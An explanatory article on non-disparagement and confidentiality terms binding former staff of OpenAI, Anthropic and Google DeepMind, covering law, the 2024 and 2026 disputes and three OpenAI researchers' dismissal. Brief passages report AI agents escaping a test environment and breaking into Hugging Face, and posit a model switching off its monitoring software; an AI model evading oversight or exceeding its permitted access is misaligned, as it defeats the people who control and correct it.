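# Non-disparagement and confidentiality terms binding former employees of AI labs

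## What confidentiality and non-disparagement terms are

Employers use confidentiality and non-disparagement terms in contracts to restrict what their staff can say. Under a confidentiality term, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, a person promises not to disclose an organisation's non-public information. Under a non-disparagement term, a person promises not to criticise the organisation, even if the criticism is true and reveals nothing confidential. Either promise can outlast the job, and some have no end date.

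Employers in many industries use confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. They became a public controversy among AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, in May 2024. That month, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had departing staff sign documents forbidding them to criticise the company for life. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* excerpts the report. A similar dispute arose at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, in October 2026. These disputes matter beyond employment law because former staff are among the few people outside a lab who know how its systems behaved before release.

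### Information and criticism

A severance agreement from McLaren Macomb, a hospital in Michigan, contains both promises. In June 2020 the hospital permanently furloughed 11 employees, who mostly greeted patients and visitors at its surgery centre, and offered each of them money to sign the agreement. Its terms are quoted in NLRB's *McLaren Macomb* (2023), a ruling by the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the main American statute on workers' collective action. Each signer promised to keep the terms secret from everyone except a spouse, legal and tax advisers, and courts or agencies with power to compel an answer. Signers also promised never to disclose information "of a confidential, privileged, or proprietary nature" learned through the job, and never to make statements to the hospital's employees or the general public that "could disparage or harm the image"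 of the hospital, its affiliates or their officers and staff. All 11 signed. The Board later held that the hospital broke labour law just by offering the agreement, and that ruling was still the Board's standard in mid-2026, according to Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb* (2026), a law firm's briefing.

The confidentiality promise depends on what the information is and whether outsiders already have it. If the hospital had published its own infection figures, a former receptionist could have repeated them without breaking that promise. Repeating them might well break the non-disparagement promise, though, because they could harm the hospital's reputation. The wording makes no exception for facts that are accurate or already in the newspapers.

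Defamation law concerns false statements that damage a reputation, but "disparaging" is a wider term. According to National Law Review's *Negotiating and Enforcing Anti-Disparagement Clauses*, a guide for employers, courts have taken it to cover "anything that detracts or discredits", and many have held that a truthful statement can qualify. In the guide's example, some former employees had settled a dispute with their old company and promised to make no "disparaging or defamatory remarks". They then told other people, accurately, that the company was under investigation for insurance fraud and other crimes. The Georgia Court of Appeals upheld the judgment against them.

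How much a term covers depends on its wording. The U.S. Congress's *Speak Out Act* (2022) defines a non-disparagement clause as one requiring a party not to make "a negative statement about another party" that relates to the contract, claim or case. The hospital's clause was broader, with no limit on subject. Prime Communications, a telecoms retailer, gave departing employees a clause expressly intended to be "as broad as possible", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NLRB Reaffirms Limits on Severance Agreements* (2026). Some clauses make an exception for truthful statements. When a judge must approve a settlement, as with claims for unpaid wages under federal law, judges typically insist on that exception or refuse the clause, according to National Law Review.

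### The three moments of signing

People sign these terms when they join, when they leave, or when they settle a dispute, and the bargain differs each time.

An employee who signs these terms at hiring gets a job in return, with a salary, access to the company's secrets and, at many technology companies, equity, meaning a share in the company's value. A confidentiality term makes sense at this point, since the company is about to show a newcomer things its competitors would like to see. Neither side yet knows what there will be to disclose or criticise, so a person who promises never to disparage the company gives up the right to comment on events that have not happened. Google DeepMind's British staff were in roughly this position. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who resigned in October 2026, posted a clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024, while still working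 there, and wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever", as reported in IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

The usual document at departure is a severance agreement. The company offers money beyond the wages and holiday pay it already owes, and the employee signs a general release, which gives up legal claims against the employer. *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*, published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces American discrimination law, includes a sample release. In it, the employee accepts the payment as a "complete and final settlement" of every claim up to the date of signing, under any federal, state or local employment law. The sample does not restrict speech, but employers add confidentiality and non-disparagement promises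 to the same document, so a person who expects only to give up the right to sue may also be agreeing to limits on what they can say. OpenAI's 2024 memo to former staff, which NBC Los Angeles reported, referred to such a "general release agreement".

A promise of this kind needs consideration, which the EEOC defines as something of value to which the person is not already entitled, given in exchange for an agreement to do or not do something. Holiday pay the worker has already earned therefore does not count as consideration for a release. Signing must also be "knowing and voluntary", which most courts judge from all the circumstances, including how clear the wording was, how long the person had to think, and whether a lawyer advised them. Workers aged 40 or over who give up age-discrimination claims must have at least 21 days to consider the offer and seven more to change their minds.

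Financial need alone does not make a signature involuntary. The EEOC describes an employee who signed an agreement in exchange for ten weeks' pay and later told a court that she had no real choice, because she was her grandchildren's guardian and her family's source of income. The court held that this was not duress.

When an employee and a company settle a dispute, the company pays, and the employee gives up a particular claim and usually agrees to keep quiet about it. Both sides know by then what the secret is and roughly what it is worth. The employee can also refuse to drop the lawsuit, which gives them leverage to ask the company to keep quiet too. Employers tend to resist because a company that promises not to disparage someone may be liable for a remark by any of its staff, including people who have never heard of the agreement. National Law Review therefore advises employers to limit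 the promise to certain individuals or managers.

This difference in timing matters under the federal Speak Out Act. Courts may not enforce a non-disclosure or non-disparagement clause in a sexual harassment or sexual assault dispute if the parties agreed to it before the dispute arose and the alleged conduct broke the law. This rule does not cover a clause in the settlement that ends such a dispute. The Act also preserves employers' right to protect trade secrets and proprietary information.

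### What a leaver stands to lose

Equity usually vests, meaning that the employee earns it in instalments by staying. A forfeiture condition is a term under which a person loses a benefit for doing, or refusing to do, a stated thing. The threat is much greater if the condition applies to vested equity, which the employee has already earned.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher at an AI lab earns $260,000 a year, or $5,000 a week. She received 4,000 units of equity when she joined, with a quarter vesting each year. She leaves after three years, when a unit is worth $500, so her 3,000 vested units are worth $1.5 million. The other 1,000 go back to the company whatever she does. In one version, the company offers her 12 weeks' severance pay, $60,000, for signing a general release with a non-disparagement term. In the other, it offers no severance pay and tells her that it will cancel her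 vested units unless she signs the same document.

| What the company offers | She signs | She refuses | Price of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severance pay in return for signing | $1,560,000 | $1,500,000 | $60,000 |
| Vested equity kept only on signing | $1,500,000 | $0 | $1,500,000 |

In the first version, she turns down extra money worth about three months' salary to stay free to speak. In the second, refusing costs her nearly six years' salary, and most of what she earned at the lab beyond her pay cheques. She can also argue in the second version that the company gave no consideration for her promise, because it is offering her what she already owns. The company can reply that the equity plan she accepted on joining made her ownership conditional from the start. The argument then returns to what she signed at hiring and how clearly it warned her.

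The condition may still apply after she signs. Under an ordinary contract, a company that objects to her newspaper interview has to sue and prove its losses, which National Law Review warns employers are often speculative or hard to quantify. It suggests seeking a court order to stop her or fixing a sum in the contract in advance, though a court may refuse to enforce a sum large enough to be a penalty. If the contract instead lets the company cancel her units when she breaches it, the company can do so without suing, and she has to sue to get $1.5 million back.

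A company whose shares are not publicly traded also has a quieter option. It can let her keep the units but exclude her from the events where staff may sell them, so that she holds $1.5 million on paper and cannot spend it.

The invented sums are small compared with the reported ones. Vox reported, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, that departing OpenAI employees could lose all their vested equity, "likely worth millions of dollars", if they declined to sign the agreement or later broke it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so.

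### Public and private employers

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech against restriction by government, not by private companies, though Americans often assume that it covers both. If a city or federal department punishes an official for speaking as a citizen, the official can bring a constitutional claim. However, *Was it something I said*, a report from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank concerned with labour, stresses that this protection is limited and rarely covers complaints about working conditions. The Supreme Court restated the rule about private organisations in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), after a private non-profit that ran public-access television channels in New York suspended two producers who had made a film critical of it. The Free Speech Clause "prohibits only governmental abridgment of speech", according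 to the opinion on FindLaw. The justices added that the non-profit might still be liable under state law or its contracts.

Andrew Kragie, an employment lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that the First Amendment "does not apply in private workplaces to protect employees' speech". In every American state except Montana, private-sector jobs are at will by default, so a company may dismiss someone for a bad reason or no reason, including for most things the person says. A lab therefore hardly needs a non-disparagement term to deter criticism from current staff. Once a researcher has left, the lab can no longer dismiss her, and its main means of keeping her silent are a contract and any money it still controls.

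Judges and agencies therefore test private terms mainly under contract law and employment law. Under contract law, they look at whether the company gave something in return, whether the wording was clear and whether the person signed freely. Employment statutes make some promises unenforceable even if a person made them freely. The EEOC states, for example, that no agreement can take away the right to file a discrimination charge with it or to assist its investigations. Other statutes cover protected disclosures, which are reports of wrongdoing or danger that a person may make without retaliation even if a contract forbids them. According to EPI's report, American whistleblower statutes generally protect people only if they tell the right audience.

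### Four statements by a former researcher

Suppose that the researcher in the example signed both a confidentiality term and a non-disparagement term, together with a promise to keep the agreement itself secret. She left because she thinks the lab takes too many risks, and she is considering four statements:

- (a) She tells an interviewer that, in her opinion, the lab is reckless.
- (b) She publishes the result of an internal safety test, in which one of the lab's models switched off the software that was monitoring it.
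- (c) She reports to a government agency that the lab is about to release a dangerous system.
- (d) She tells a reporter that she signed an exit agreement, and nothing more.

The non-disparagement term clearly covers statement (a), but the confidentiality term does not, because calling the lab reckless reveals no information. Proving that the lab was reckless would not excuse her. The lab would have little recourse under defamation law, because her remark is an opinion and asserts no false fact.

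Confidentiality terms exist to protect information like the test result in statement (b), and a company can have good reasons to keep such information private, for instance if the details would help other people disable the monitor. The result also makes the lab look bad, so under wording like the hospital's, she would break both promises by making the statement. If the lab had already published the result, she would break only the non-disparagement promise.

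Read literally, both terms also cover the report to an agency in statement (c). The McLaren Macomb agreement made an exception for legal compulsion, but only to the requirement to keep the agreement's own terms secret, and a former employee who goes to an agency voluntarily is not legally compelled. She is protected only if a statute covers reports about this danger to this agency.

Statement (d) criticises nobody and reveals nothing about the lab's technology, so only the promise to keep the agreement secret covers it. A promise that covers only the agreement's terms may still leave a person free to say that the agreement exists. Vox reported that merely acknowledging OpenAI's agreement violated it. Under such a rule, outsiders who hear nothing from a former employee cannot tell whether she has no complaint or has promised not to make one. American labour law distinguishes between these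 two kinds of secrecy in arbitration. In a case about the grocery chain Ralphs, the NLRB (2026) allowed an employer to keep the content and outcome of arbitration confidential, but held unanimously that it could not stop employees communicating about the arbitration's existence.

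## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had their staff sign

More is public about OpenAI's exit terms than about the other two labs', because former employees gave the paperwork to Vox. The evidence on Google DeepMind's terms is a clause that a former scientist posted online and a contract that the Washington Post read. Nobody has published the wording of Anthropic's terms, so outsiders know about them only from an allegation and the company's answer to it.

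### OpenAI's exit paperwork

In mid-May 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced that they were leaving the company. They had led its team working on controlling AI systems much smarter than humans, and OpenAI disbanded the team within days. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", NBC Bay Area reported. Other former employees said almost nothing. On 17 May, in the Vox article that Willison quotes, Kelsey Piper attributed their silence to OpenAI's exit agreement, which imposed a lifelong ban on criticism of the company and on mentioning the agreement itself.

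The threat to their equity came from several documents. OpenAI kept employees' equity as units in a holding company. According to Vox's second story, published on 22 May, that company's incorporation papers gave it almost unlimited power to take units back from people who had left, or to stop them selling. OpenAI also sent departing employees a separation letter. According to a passage that Hasnain, a blogger, copied from Vox, anyone with vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. The promises about speech came with that release, and anyone who later broke them could also lose their units.

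Vox reported that OpenAI gave departing employees nothing in return for signing except the equity they had already earned. According to Business Insider, Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Some people had much less than 60 days to decide. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination documents expired after seven days, according to the passage in Pixel Envy. The two departing employees had a week to weigh a lifelong promise against what could be millions of dollars, which Piper pointed out was little time to find a lawyer.

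Most departing employees signed. One declined the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped telling him that it could cancel his equity if he refused, and instead said it could prevent him from selling it. He called what he faced on leaving a "legal retaliation toolbox".

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in spring 2024 and did not sign. He wrote that he quit "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", as Christian reported in *OpenAI Employees Forced to Sign NDA Preventing Them From Ever Criticizing Company*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

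Kokotajlo confirmed publicly that he had to give up his equity to leave OpenAI without signing its non-disparagement agreement. Kevin Roose of the New York Times put the equity's value at about $1.7 million, which was most of what Kokotajlo owned. Because he didn't sign, he could explain why he had left and tell people that OpenAI had asked him to promise silence, which those who signed could not do.

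OpenAI's first response to Vox seemed to contradict Kokotajlo. The company said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and would not do so "if people do not sign a release or nondisparagement agreement when they exit". When Vox asked whether this was a change of policy, OpenAI replied only that the statement "reflects reality". Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI may never have cancelled any units. Kokotajlo based his decision on the company's letter, which said people would lose their units unless they signed.

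Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that in June 2024 a group of current and former employees accused OpenAI in the New York Times of using hardball tactics to keep workers quiet. The group also published an open letter asking AI labs to let staff warn the public.

### What OpenAI's leaders said they knew

Sam Altman apologised on 18 May, the day after Vox's first story. In his post, he denied that OpenAI had ever taken back vested equity, but accepted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity and that it should never have been there. He wrote of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

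In an internal message that leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. He wrote that the delay in catching it was "on me".

Vox then published documents signed by the executives. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then OpenAI's vice president of people, had signed the separation letter with the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disclosure agreement. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023. Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman did know.

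The evidence is stronger against Kwon than against Altman. Kwon said his team had only recently discovered the practice, but he had signed a letter telling a departing employee in one plain sentence to sign the release or lose the units. Altman signed papers that gave the company a broad power over equity, which shows that he approved the power but not that he knew the staff who handled departures were using it to obtain promises of silence. Still, a chief executive who signs such a power might be expected to ask what it is for.

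### The release of 23 May 2024

On 23 May, the day after Vox published the documents, OpenAI wrote to each former employee and shared the message with current staff. OpenAI acknowledged that the person might have been told to sign a general release with a non-disparagement provision to keep vested units. It said that "OpenAI has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not the person had signed. That assurance covered Kokotajlo. According to NBC Bay Area, OpenAI also said it would not enforce any other non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms the person had signed. A non-solicitation term is a promise not to recruit the company's staff or pursue its customers.

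In a public statement the same day, OpenAI said it would also remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork, which helped people who had not left yet. It said it would release former employees from their existing promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering "a majority of past employees".

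A mutual provision is one in which OpenAI also promised not to criticise the employee. OpenAI had a reasonable case for treating these separately, since it might not want to free the employee while remaining bound itself. But employers usually resist making such promises, so the people who obtained them were probably those with the most bargaining power, such as founders and senior managers, who are also likely to have known the most about how OpenAI made its decisions. OpenAI did not say in the statement how many people the exception covered or who they were.

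The published passages also contain no assurance that former employees could take part in sales of units, although OpenAI had used exclusion from those sales as a threat. OpenAI offered to release people from promises about criticism and recruitment, but not from the duty to keep company information secret. A former researcher could therefore call OpenAI reckless after 23 May, but could still be in breach if she published the result of an unreleased safety test.

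Kwon told Bloomberg that the company was sorry for the distress it had caused. Another spokesperson's apology was for "only changing this language now".

### Anthropic's severance agreements

At the end of June 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, made a similar allegation about Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He said he was confident, from private information he could not share, that Anthropic had asked at least one employee to promise never to say anything bad about the company or anything that might hurt its business. By his account, the employee also promised to keep the agreement secret and stood to receive a significant sum for signing. He said he knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity. He produced no document and declined to guess how many people had signed.

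Several people with ties to Anthropic answered him. One who had left in June 2023 had neither been offered nor signed such an agreement. A current employee had just reread their contract and found nothing of the kind. Anthropic had therefore not asked everyone to sign, but it could still have asked some people. As another participant pointed out, current staff would not yet have seen the paperwork for leavers. Anyone who had signed a secret agreement would also not be free to say so.

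Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in the same discussion in July and confirmed much of the allegation. Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had never tied them to vested equity. It had decided that routine use of these terms conflicted with its mission and had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June.

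He was less definite about secrecy. He said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that the company regretted that some earlier agreements had been unclear on this point, but he did not concede that they forbade signers to mention them. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the wording was only vague or imposed the ban Habryka alleged. Vague wording may still have kept cautious signers quiet, since they would have had to risk a breach to find out whether they could speak.

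McCandlish also said that Anthropic would not enforce the old agreements against people who wanted to raise concerns about safety at the company. OpenAI's release was wider, freeing people to criticise the company on any subject unless their agreement was mutual. Anthropic's assurance would cover a former researcher who thought its testing was careless, but whether it would cover one who objected to its treatment of staff or its choice of customers depends on how broadly one reads "safety".

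### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

The dispute at Google DeepMind began with military contracts. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models in classified settings, and around 600 employees signed a petition against such work. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who left in June, later wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign such a deal, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Researchers who left said that Google could see little of what the military did with its models and had no clear power to stop a particular use. Google has said that its military agreements restrict mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

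Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power more efficiently through electricity grids. She stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She also objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract under which Google and Amazon serve the Israeli government. Her last day was 20 October, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026). She published her farewell letter to colleagues and added that she was speaking for herself and not for Google.

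She knew that her contract forbade this. "In principle I'm not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life", she told the BBC in an interview published on 21 October. Most of what she said would matter little under a confidentiality term, because the two contracts she criticised were public knowledge and her view that Google was complicit in genocide was a moral judgement about them. She came closer to revealing inside information when she told Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026), a podcast report, that people inside Google and an outside consultancy had warned the company before it signed Nimbus that the contract could facilitate human rights violations.

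Liguori told Democracy Now!'s *Meet AI Engineer Who Resigned from DeepMind* (2026) that attention to AI agents "going rogue" distracts people from the human choice to put these systems into military use without limits. Because her main warning was not that AI might escape human control, an assurance like Anthropic's, limited to concerns about safety, might not have protected her.

Andreas Kirsch, who had resigned earlier that month, posted the clause from his 2024 agreement on the day of Liguori's BBC interview and complained that it made no exception for protected disclosures. He had objected to it in a formal internal protected disclosure in September and said that nothing had changed, according to IBTimes UK. He wrote that staff were "scared to speak out about AI safety and its uses in warfare" because of their contracts, in a post quoted in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign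 over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026). Kirsch also told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for it to deploy AI responsibly in military and classified settings.

After the two resignations, current staff reread their own contracts, and some in Britain found the same clause. Many seem to have signed without noticing it, or had forgotten it, which is easier with a contract signed at hiring than with a document that determines whether a departing employee keeps her equity. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji reading "1984". Two current employees spoke anonymously to the Washington Post, which also read a contract. The promise in it continued after employment and had no end date, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026). NDTV reported that one of the two said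 the public deserved to know about the technology's effects, and that "often this is the only way that people find out about the harms".

Google first responded on Friday 30 October, when an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently updated its terms for new hires, "removing the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses". The spokesperson also said that Google had always encouraged open discussion of safety, and the company pointed to internal channels for raising concerns.

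Staff hired after the change may not criticise Google while they work there but are free to do so once they leave. Those who signed the older contract are still bound for life on paper, and have only the executive's word that the company will not enforce the clause. Current staff therefore asked Google to delete it from existing contracts. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) described the old contracts as still in dispute on 5 November, and Google has announced no change to them since.

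Google has not said how many people signed the clause or when it first used it. The version Kirsch posted dates from 2024, but Liguori joined in 2023. The reports concern staff in Britain and don't establish whether colleagues elsewhere, or Turner, had the same term. They also don't mention any link to equity or a fixed sum payable for a breach. Coverage up to early November reports no legal action by Google against Liguori or Kirsch.

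### The three sets of terms compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When staff signed | On leaving | On taking severance pay; on hiring in some countries outside the US | While employed |
| Duration | Life | For ever, according to the allegation; text not public | No end date |
| Price of refusing or breaking the terms | Loss of all vested equity, or exclusion from sales of it | Loss of the severance offer for refusing; penalty for breach not public | None reported |
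| Secrecy about the terms | Signers could not acknowledge the agreement | Alleged; Anthropic called some wording unclear and said signers may disclose | None reported |
| What the company withdrew | In May 2024, the clause for future leavers, and existing promises unless mutual | From June 2024, the clause in standard agreements; no enforcement against signers who raise safety concerns | In autumn 2026, the post-employment part for new hires; a promise not to enforce it against leavers |

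OpenAI had the harshest financial and secrecy terms, but its withdrawal of them also covered the most people. Google's clause reportedly carried no financial threat, but it is the only one of the three that remains in current employees' contracts.

OpenAI and Google both changed course within about two weeks of the first press report, after the terms had been in place for years. Kirsch said his internal complaint in September achieved nothing. McCandlish said Anthropic's review began before Habryka made his allegation, but after Vox had exposed OpenAI's terms.

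### Other labs

Meta, which also develops AI models, went further than any of these three in one case by enforcing its terms. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta policy director, published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. Meta began arbitration, citing a non-disparagement term in her 2017 severance agreement, and an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. She had not worked on AI, and the order does not show what Meta asks of its AI researchers when they leave.

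No comparable document seems to have become public from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, or from the leading Chinese labs. That is only weak evidence that they have no such terms. OpenAI's provision dated from 2019, and no one outside the company reported it for five years.

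## The view that a freely signed promise should be kept

People who defend confidentiality and non-disparagement terms start from the ordinary view that an adult who accepts something of value in return for a promise should keep it. They see nothing suspicious in the secrecy. The Heritage Foundation pointed out in *'Sunshine' Should Not Trump Privacy in Civil Litigation* (2009) that the parties to nearly all contracts keep them private. Legal scholars have mostly argued about promises of silence that settle claims over sexual harassment or dangerous products, and some of their arguments apply to AI labs better than others.

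### Consent and payment

On this view, each person is the best judge of what her silence is worth. *Shedding Light on Secret Settlements* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2025) collects arguments from lawyers who think so. Gloria Allred, who represents victims of sexual assault, says many of them want secrecy so that relatives, colleagues or future employers do not learn what happened. Jeannie Suk Gersen, a Harvard law professor, adds that silence is sometimes the only thing a weaker party has to bargain with. If courts refused to enforce promises of silence, nobody would pay for them, and people who wanted to sell their silence could not.

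Bachar (2025), in *Just Tort Settlements*, asked 500 Americans without legal training to imagine that a defective product had injured them, and another 500 to imagine that they had been sexually harassed at work. Both groups were less willing to accept a confidential settlement than a public one, but larger offers made them more willing to settle, even confidentially. This suggests that most people see confidentiality as a drawback but will accept it for enough money, though the participants were volunteers imagining a dispute.

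OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. By his account, summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, this happened just before equity worth close to $1 million was due to vest, and OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed the exit documents. He refused. Thezvi notes that OpenAI was at least offering him something he did not already own, but suspects that it may have timed the dismissal to gain that leverage.

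Keeping a promise can also benefit the person who made it. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI systems, signed OpenAI's general release when she left the company. She later wrote that the threat of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She wanted a reputation for keeping the agreements she signed, so that labs would trust her with confidential information.

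### Ending a dispute for good

Richard Posner, a judge who helped found the economic study of law, argued that secrecy encourages defendants to settle large cases, because a public judgment would invite similar claims. He thought the plaintiff would usually agree because she would get more money sooner.

For example, suppose a former employee sues a company, and both sides expect the court to award her $300,000. A trial would cost each side $100,000. She should accept any offer above $200,000, which is what a trial would leave her, and the company should pay up to $400,000 to avoid a trial. If the company also expects publicity from a trial or an open settlement to cost it $250,000 in further claims, it should pay up to $650,000 for a secret settlement. If the two sides split the difference, she gets $300,000 from an open settlement and $425,000 from a secret one.

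A ban on secrecy need not stop people settling. With the same figures, both sides would still prefer an open settlement of $300,000 to a trial. They would need secrecy to settle only if they disagreed widely about the likely outcome in court. If she expected the court to award $600,000, she would turn down anything under $500,000, and the company would pay that much only if she agreed to stay silent.

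Some lawyers predicted that settlements would collapse without secrecy. Mike Delikat, who defends employers, said there was "no middle ground" between paying for silence and not paying. Engstrom and colleagues checked this prediction using California's STAND Act, which since 2019 has barred settlements from hiding the facts of sexual harassment, sexual assault and sex discrimination cases, though the parties may still hide the amount. They analysed more than 250,000 filings in Los Angeles and compared the cases that the Act covered with other employment cases. Monthly filings fell by 8 to 12 per cent, depending on the comparison group. Before the Act, 40 per cent of covered cases lasted at least 18 months, and that share rose by at most about five percentage points. Of the 15 lawyers who gave a clear answer about settlement sums, only one thought the Act had weakened claimants' bargaining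 position.

This is good evidence against the worst predictions, but it comes from one county and one kind of dispute, and some lawyers were evading or ignoring the ban, which may have hidden part of its effect. Moss (2007), in *Illuminating Secrecy*, had argued that nobody could predict the net effect of such a ban, because it would push some parties to settle secretly before filing a lawsuit but would also give later claimants better information.

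Levmore and Fagan (2018), in *Semi-confidential Settlements in Civil, Criminal, and Sexual Assault Cases*, offer a subtler defence. A claimant who knows how exposed a company is to other people's claims can demand more for her silence, so the company pays heavily for its wrongdoing without a string of lawsuits. The argument fails if she does not know that the wrongdoing is part of a pattern. In some settings, Levmore and Fagan therefore prefer disclosing the substance of a settlement and keeping only the sum secret.

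### Protecting research

The investment argument applies more directly to AI labs. A lab may run hundreds of failed experiments before it finds a training method that works, and a rival that learns the method can skip those experiments. The lab cannot use the method without telling its researchers, and some of them will later work for rivals. If it could not rely on their promises, it would tell fewer of them or spend less on the research. Daughety and Reinganum (1999), who model confidential settlements, list trade secrets among the interests that supporters of secrecy want to protect.

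OpenAI has made this argument on its own behalf. In a court filing of 27 November 2026, it accused Apple of obtaining its hardware product plans through a man who worked at OpenAI for six months and then returned to Apple, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. Apple had sued OpenAI in July, alleging that OpenAI had used former Apple staff to take Apple's secrets. OpenAI also complained in the filing that Apple's employment practices were designed to "trap" staff and scare them out of leaving. OpenAI therefore wants the law to protect its own secrets after people leave, but also thinks a large employer can use secrecy to keep staff from leaving.

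### Trust between colleagues, and dangerous leaks

In June 2024, current and former staff of AI labs published an open letter asking for freedom to criticise the labs and for protection from punishment if they made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI replied that this would let safety staff disclose whatever they saw fit. He described an unwritten bargain under which lab leaders let employees talk publicly about AI catastrophe as long as nobody shared confidential information. If safety staff broke it, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and the people best placed to spot a problem might hear of it only after release.

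Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed. She wrote that colleagues ask for her views on ethical concerns before a launch, even though they know she might delay it, because they trust her to be reasonable. Her experience answers part of Achiam's worry, since it shows that people will invite someone who may object in the meeting. It doesn't show that they would invite someone who might publish what she heard there.

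Achiam also warned that leaks from AI labs could be "outright dangerous". A hostile state that obtained a training method could build a similar model with fewer precautions. Details of a lab's security could help criminals steal a model, and a precise account of how a model broke into a computer network could help them copy the attack before anyone fixed the weakness. For the same reason, security researchers often report a software flaw to its maker before telling the public. Some of OpenAI's critics share these fears. Before his dismissal, Aschenbrenner wrote a memo warning that the company's secrets needed better protection against Chinese espionage.

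Anthropic acted on a similar concern in October 2026, when it gave METR's staff access to its systems much like that of its own employees. It told employees to share information with METR staff, but it excluded some categories, including the architecture of its models, because of the risk of leaks.

The danger argument does not depend on consent. A researcher who never signed anything would still have good reason not to publish instructions for an attack, and governments defend the lifelong secrecy duties of intelligence officers in similar terms. The argument also applies only to the dangerous details, so she could say that a model had broken out of its test environment and that managers had ignored the escape, without explaining how it happened.

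### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for their investigation, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the incident. Both were campaigning to preserve researchers' ability to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works on a task. Their colleague Jasmine Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research could keep up.

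On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies passing any confidential information to The Information. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

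OpenAI said on 1 October that it had fired three employees because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three responded a week later with a public letter to the company's safety committees. OpenAI's research leaders then said they had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and denied that raising safety concerns had played any part in the firings. They added that they could not do their work "without a high degree of trust", in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full.

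The researchers deny sharing company secrets with anyone outside. In their letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they had not leaked the story and did not know who had. Each also disputed the reason OpenAI had given them in person:

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI had dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. Talking to METR was his job.
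- Balesni said that he learned in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety groups. He had shared a proposal with Greenblatt to keep models' reasoning readable, but said that OpenAI had authorised the conversation and that he had removed company secrets first.
- Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for access to an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting work and had asked the company to remove it. She opened one sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

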